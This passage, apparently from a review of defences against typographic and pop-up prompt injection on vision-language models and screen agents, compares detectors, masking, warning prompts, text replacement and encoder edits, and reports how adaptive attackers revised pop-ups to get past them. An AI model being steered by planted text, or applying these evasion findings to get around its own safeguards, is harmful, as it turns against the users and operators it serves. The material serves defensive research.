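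False alarms were the main drawback when Zhang and colleagues retrained a detector called WARD on the attack pages from their pop-up tests of web agents. The rate of completed attacks fell from 91.5% to 0% for an agent that used only screenshots, and from 87.0% to 0% for one that also had the page's code. But false alarms on harmless pop-ups rose from 1.1% to 38.9% for the first agent and to 76.7% for the second. The starting rates come from a fixed set of pages, so the 0% doesn't show how well the retrained detector would work against an attacker who adapts to it.

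In their blog post, Balakrishnan and colleagues suggest using embedding distance alongside safety training to flag risky images, since it takes little computation. However well distance correlates with ASR, this requires a cut-off below which images are flagged. With JinaCLIP, the average distance is 1.192 for 10-pixel text and 1.242 for 8-pixel text. A cut-off of 1.2 would therefore miss a typical 8-pixel image, although Mistral complied with 67.9% of the requests at that size. A cut-off of 1.25 would catch typical images at both sizes, but would probably flag more harmless images too. The post gives no detection or false-alarm rate.

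The study also compared each image with the exact text drawn in it, which a defender doesn't know in advance. A working filter would have to compare images with a library of known attacks and might miss new wording.

### Ignoring, masking or replacing the text

Ling and colleagues tested two prompts and two kinds of masking as defences against their printed instructions. The strict prompt told the model to ignore all text in the environment, while the loose prompt told it to ignore only text that was irrelevant to the task or potentially harmful. Strict masking hid all the text that an OCR program found, and loose masking hid only listed keywords.

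All four defences lowered the ASR, but the loose versions consistently let more attacks through. Strict masking worked best, though it would also hide the shop signs that a navigation assistant needs to direct someone to a restaurant in a mall, one of the paper's examples of how people use these models. Loose masking keeps most signs readable but misses any attack that contains none of the listed words.

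The paper describes this loss of usefulness without measuring it. It compares the defences by model, not by distance, angle or blur, and tests them against an attack that the researchers hadn't adapted to them. Strict masking could do worse on distant signs if the OCR program fails to detect text that the VLM can still read.

Warnings made no useful difference in the pop-up tests. With three published warning prompts, attacks succeeded in 89.4% to 93.7% of runs when agents had the page's code and in 96.5% to 98.7% when they had only screenshots. These rates were at least as high as those without a defence. Cao and colleagues had also found that existing defences gave only limited protection.

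The warnings may have failed because the pop-ups were worded like ordinary sign-in requests or security checks rather than the malicious instructions that the prompts warned about. Several of the defences in the same benchmark reduced attack success to nearly zero against older pop-ups that stated the harmful task openly.

*QuISE* (Lu, Yin and Huang, 2026) replaces suspicious text instead of hiding it. The protected model lists the text it can read, and a separate program locates it. The model then picks out the words that could affect its answer to the user's question. Software makes two copies of the image, replacing these words with different irrelevant ones in each. If both copies lead to the same valid answer, the system uses it. Otherwise, it keeps the answer from the original image. If the user asks what a sign says, the two copies should produce different answers, so the system would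 keep the original one.

Across four VLMs, each tested on 8,558 attacked images, QuISE corrected 67.9% to 75.0% of the errors the attacks caused. It introduced errors into 0.5% to 1.1% of the answers that were correct despite the attack.

Having the protected model do the reading avoids much of the mismatch, since text that the model can't read is unlikely to mislead it. But the mismatch returns if the second program can't locate the text, because QuISE then leaves the image unchanged, with the attack still in it. The tests used attacks from three existing benchmarks, including one with photographed notes, so none had been adapted to QuISE. These attacks also relied mainly on misleading words. Instructions could be harder to remove, because the model has to read them while choosing what to replace.

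### Attackers who adapt to the defence

SnapGuard searches a screenshot for phrases that prompt an action, such as a request for a password, and measures how much brightness varies across the image. It flags images with unusually little variation. Du and colleagues tested it on 2,185 attack images and 948 harmless ones. It caught an average of 66% of attacks across eight types and raised false alarms on 9% of harmless images. GPT-4o, when asked to judge the images, caught 55% of attacks with no false alarms but took 14.5 seconds per image, compared with SnapGuard's 1.8.

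SnapGuard's lead over GPT-4o comes from attacks without readable text. Three of the eight attack types alter an image's pixels to mislead the agent, and GPT-4o caught at most 4% of those. On four types that use visible pop-ups, posts or messages, GPT-4o caught an average of 90% and SnapGuard 76%. For typographic attacks, GPT-4o is slower but better at both catching attacks and avoiding false alarms.

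Du and colleagues added Gaussian noise to represent compression, rescaling and low-resolution screens, and SnapGuard continued to perform well. But noise is a poor substitute for those conditions because it adds fine variation to an image, whereas blur and heavy compression mostly remove it. A blurred but harmless page could therefore fall below SnapGuard's fixed threshold and be flagged as an attack.

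Something similar happened in the pop-up tests, where SnapGuard cut completed attacks from 89.3% to 15.9% for agents with page code, largely because plain borders around their screenshots pushed most of the attack pages below the threshold. It raised no alarms in 60 runs on harmless pages, so the plain pop-up boxes probably also contributed. Most of SnapGuard's success had little to do with reading the attacker's words.

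Zhang and colleagues then let an automated attacker that knew how each defence worked revise the pop-ups for up to ten rounds, using that defence's feedback. The table gives the percentage of attacks completed on the original and adapted pages. ICD (In-Context Defense) puts examples of cautious behaviour in the agent's prompt, and DeAction checks each action before the agent carries it out.

| Defence | Page code and screenshots: original | Adapted | Screenshots only: original | Adapted |
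|---|---|---|---|---|
| WARD-2B, before retraining | 87.0 | 92.0 | 91.5 | 96.1 |
| SnapGuard | 15.9 | 80.6 | 24.3 | 78.3 |
| ICD | 90.9 | 95.2 | 36.9 | 69.8 |
| DeAction | 70.4 | 74.1 | 60.9 | 88.3 |

The defences that had looked strongest lost the most effectiveness against adapted attacks. These attacks succeeded about 92% of the time with both kinds of agent, averaged over all the defences tested. The rates come from three fresh runs of each chosen page, so lucky successes during the search don't inflate them.

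The attacker may not need access to the target agent. Pages adapted against Qwen3-VL-8B also worked on two other models without further changes, with average success rates of 84% to 95%. The benchmark doesn't measure the effect of text size, angle or blur, so an attacker who also exploited the detector's legibility limit might do better.

Anthropic's safeguards for its Opus 4.6 screen agent also failed to stop a persistent attacker, but the tests varied the number of attempts rather than the visual condition.

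### Limits on what an agent may do

An operator can also control what the agent does after reading the text. DeAction uses a VLM to compare each proposed action with the user's task. It remained fairly effective against adapted attacks on agents that receive page code, but it raised false alarms in 43 of 60 harmless runs with these agents, compared with five of 60 with screenshot-only agents. DeAction's VLM receives the same screenshot as the agent, so misleading text on the page can affect it too.

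A fixed rule doesn't use the image, so it would work equally well for 8-pixel and 28-pixel text. For example, the operator might block program downloads, allow only listed websites or require the user's approval for payments. In the pop-up tests, the attacker's web address was in the page's code but not visible in the screenshot. A rule applied before the browser opens the address could therefore check it, while a screenshot classifier couldn't. The benchmark includes no such rule, so it doesn't show how many attacks one would stop.

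Fixed rules can't stop an attack that needs only permitted actions. An agent that answers emails must be able to send them, and a delivery robot must be able to stop. For these systems, the rules limit the damage an attacker can do but don't make the model harder to mislead.

### Encoders that read less

CLIP's encoder produces a summary of the whole image as well as a list of numbers for each patch. Its attention heads move information between parts of the image. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) found that a small group of these heads carries written words into the summary. They ranked the heads by how much of their attention fell on printed text and tested them one by one, switching off only those whose removal improved accuracy on attacked images. They stopped before accuracy on ordinary images fell by a full percentage point, and never switched off more than 10.1% of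 the heads.

Switching off attention heads raised accuracy on three collections of real attack photographs by 9 to 31 percentage points across five sizes of CLIP, and lowered accuracy on ImageNet-100, a set of ordinary photographs, by less than one point. On one of the three collections, an earlier method called Defense-Prefix, which adds a learned prefix to the labels, did much better. It raised one model's accuracy from 50.6% to 82.8%, compared with 60.6% for switching off heads.

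The method suits systems that don't need to read text. In a model for diagnosing skin cancer, printed labels lowered accuracy by up to 22%, and switching off the heads raised accuracy under attack by up to 19.3%. But Hufe and colleagues warn that the benefit may not carry over to VLMs such as LLaVA, which also use information from individual patches, through which words can still reach the language model. In the SCAM study, replacing LLaVA's encoder with one more resistant to written words brought no improvement.

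Two later papers are more encouraging. In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) locate the relevant heads without labelled images and report improvements of up to 46.9% under attack, with an accuracy loss of up to 1% on ordinary images. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) reports that adjusting attention inside the encoders of full VLMs made the models' answers about attacked images substantially more accurate.

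Hufe and colleagues' main results combine photographs taken under different conditions, so they don't show whether the same heads carry information about small, tilted or blurred words. Adaptive testing doesn't require gradients (the calculations that show which small changes would help), although the researchers consider it infeasible because an attacker can't use them to optimise readable text against the defence. The attacker in the pop-up tests used only feedback, and a similar search over words and positions could test a changed encoder.

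### Whether poor viewing conditions protect a system

If blur and distance weaken attacks, an operator might rely on a poor camera image or deliberately blur the input as a defence. This would work if the degradation lowers the attack success rate, the attacker can't compensate, and the system doesn't need the text that becomes unreadable.

Degrading the text usually lowers the attack success rate (ASR), but often not enough to stop the attacks. In tests by Balakrishnan and colleagues, heavy blur almost eliminated successful attacks on Claude but left an ASR of 25% to 27% for Mistral and Qwen. Night driving hardly affected the attack on the vehicle. Song and colleagues found that models refused moderately degraded text less often than sharp text, which can make it more dangerous.

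Deliberate distortion has worked better against attacks that make small changes to an image's pixels. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) found in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* that strong random transformations raised the performance of ordinary VLMs under such attacks from near zero to about the level of specially hardened ones. These attacks rely on fine patterns that a transformation disrupts, and in these tests the attacker didn't know about the transformation.

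Words survive distortion much better. In experiments for QuISE, Lu and colleagues blurred, faded, rotated or shrank the attack text, or changed its font. These changes raised two models' average accuracy from 57.1% to 64.6%, recovering only about a quarter of the accuracy lost to the attack. Removing the text or changing its meaning raised accuracy to 86.6%, close to the 88.9% on clean images. Stronger blur would presumably recover more, but an operator who doesn't know where the attack text is would have to blur the whole image.

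An attacker who controls the letter size can compensate for distance and blur by using larger letters. By the earlier formula, a blur of σ = 5 pixels, which almost erases 20-pixel text, leaves 45% of the contrast in 50-pixel text. Someone who prints a sign or owns a web page can use letters that large, but someone who posts a comment usually can't.

Most screen agents don't meet the last condition, because they have to read menus, prices and error messages. Blur strong enough to hide an attacker's comment would also hide a button label of the same size. Shrinking page images has a similar drawback, as the document tests showed. An agent that can zoom in would recover the lost detail, including any attack text.

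It is hard to find a case where the attacker can't compensate for blurring and the system doesn't need to read the text. Where a website fixes the attacker's font size, the agent usually has to read other text of that size. A camera system that doesn't need to read, such as one that counts cars, often faces an attacker who can print letters as large as they like. A camera fixed above a narrow conveyor belt might be an exception, because a large sign wouldn't fit, but masking all text there would lose less of the picture than blurring everything.
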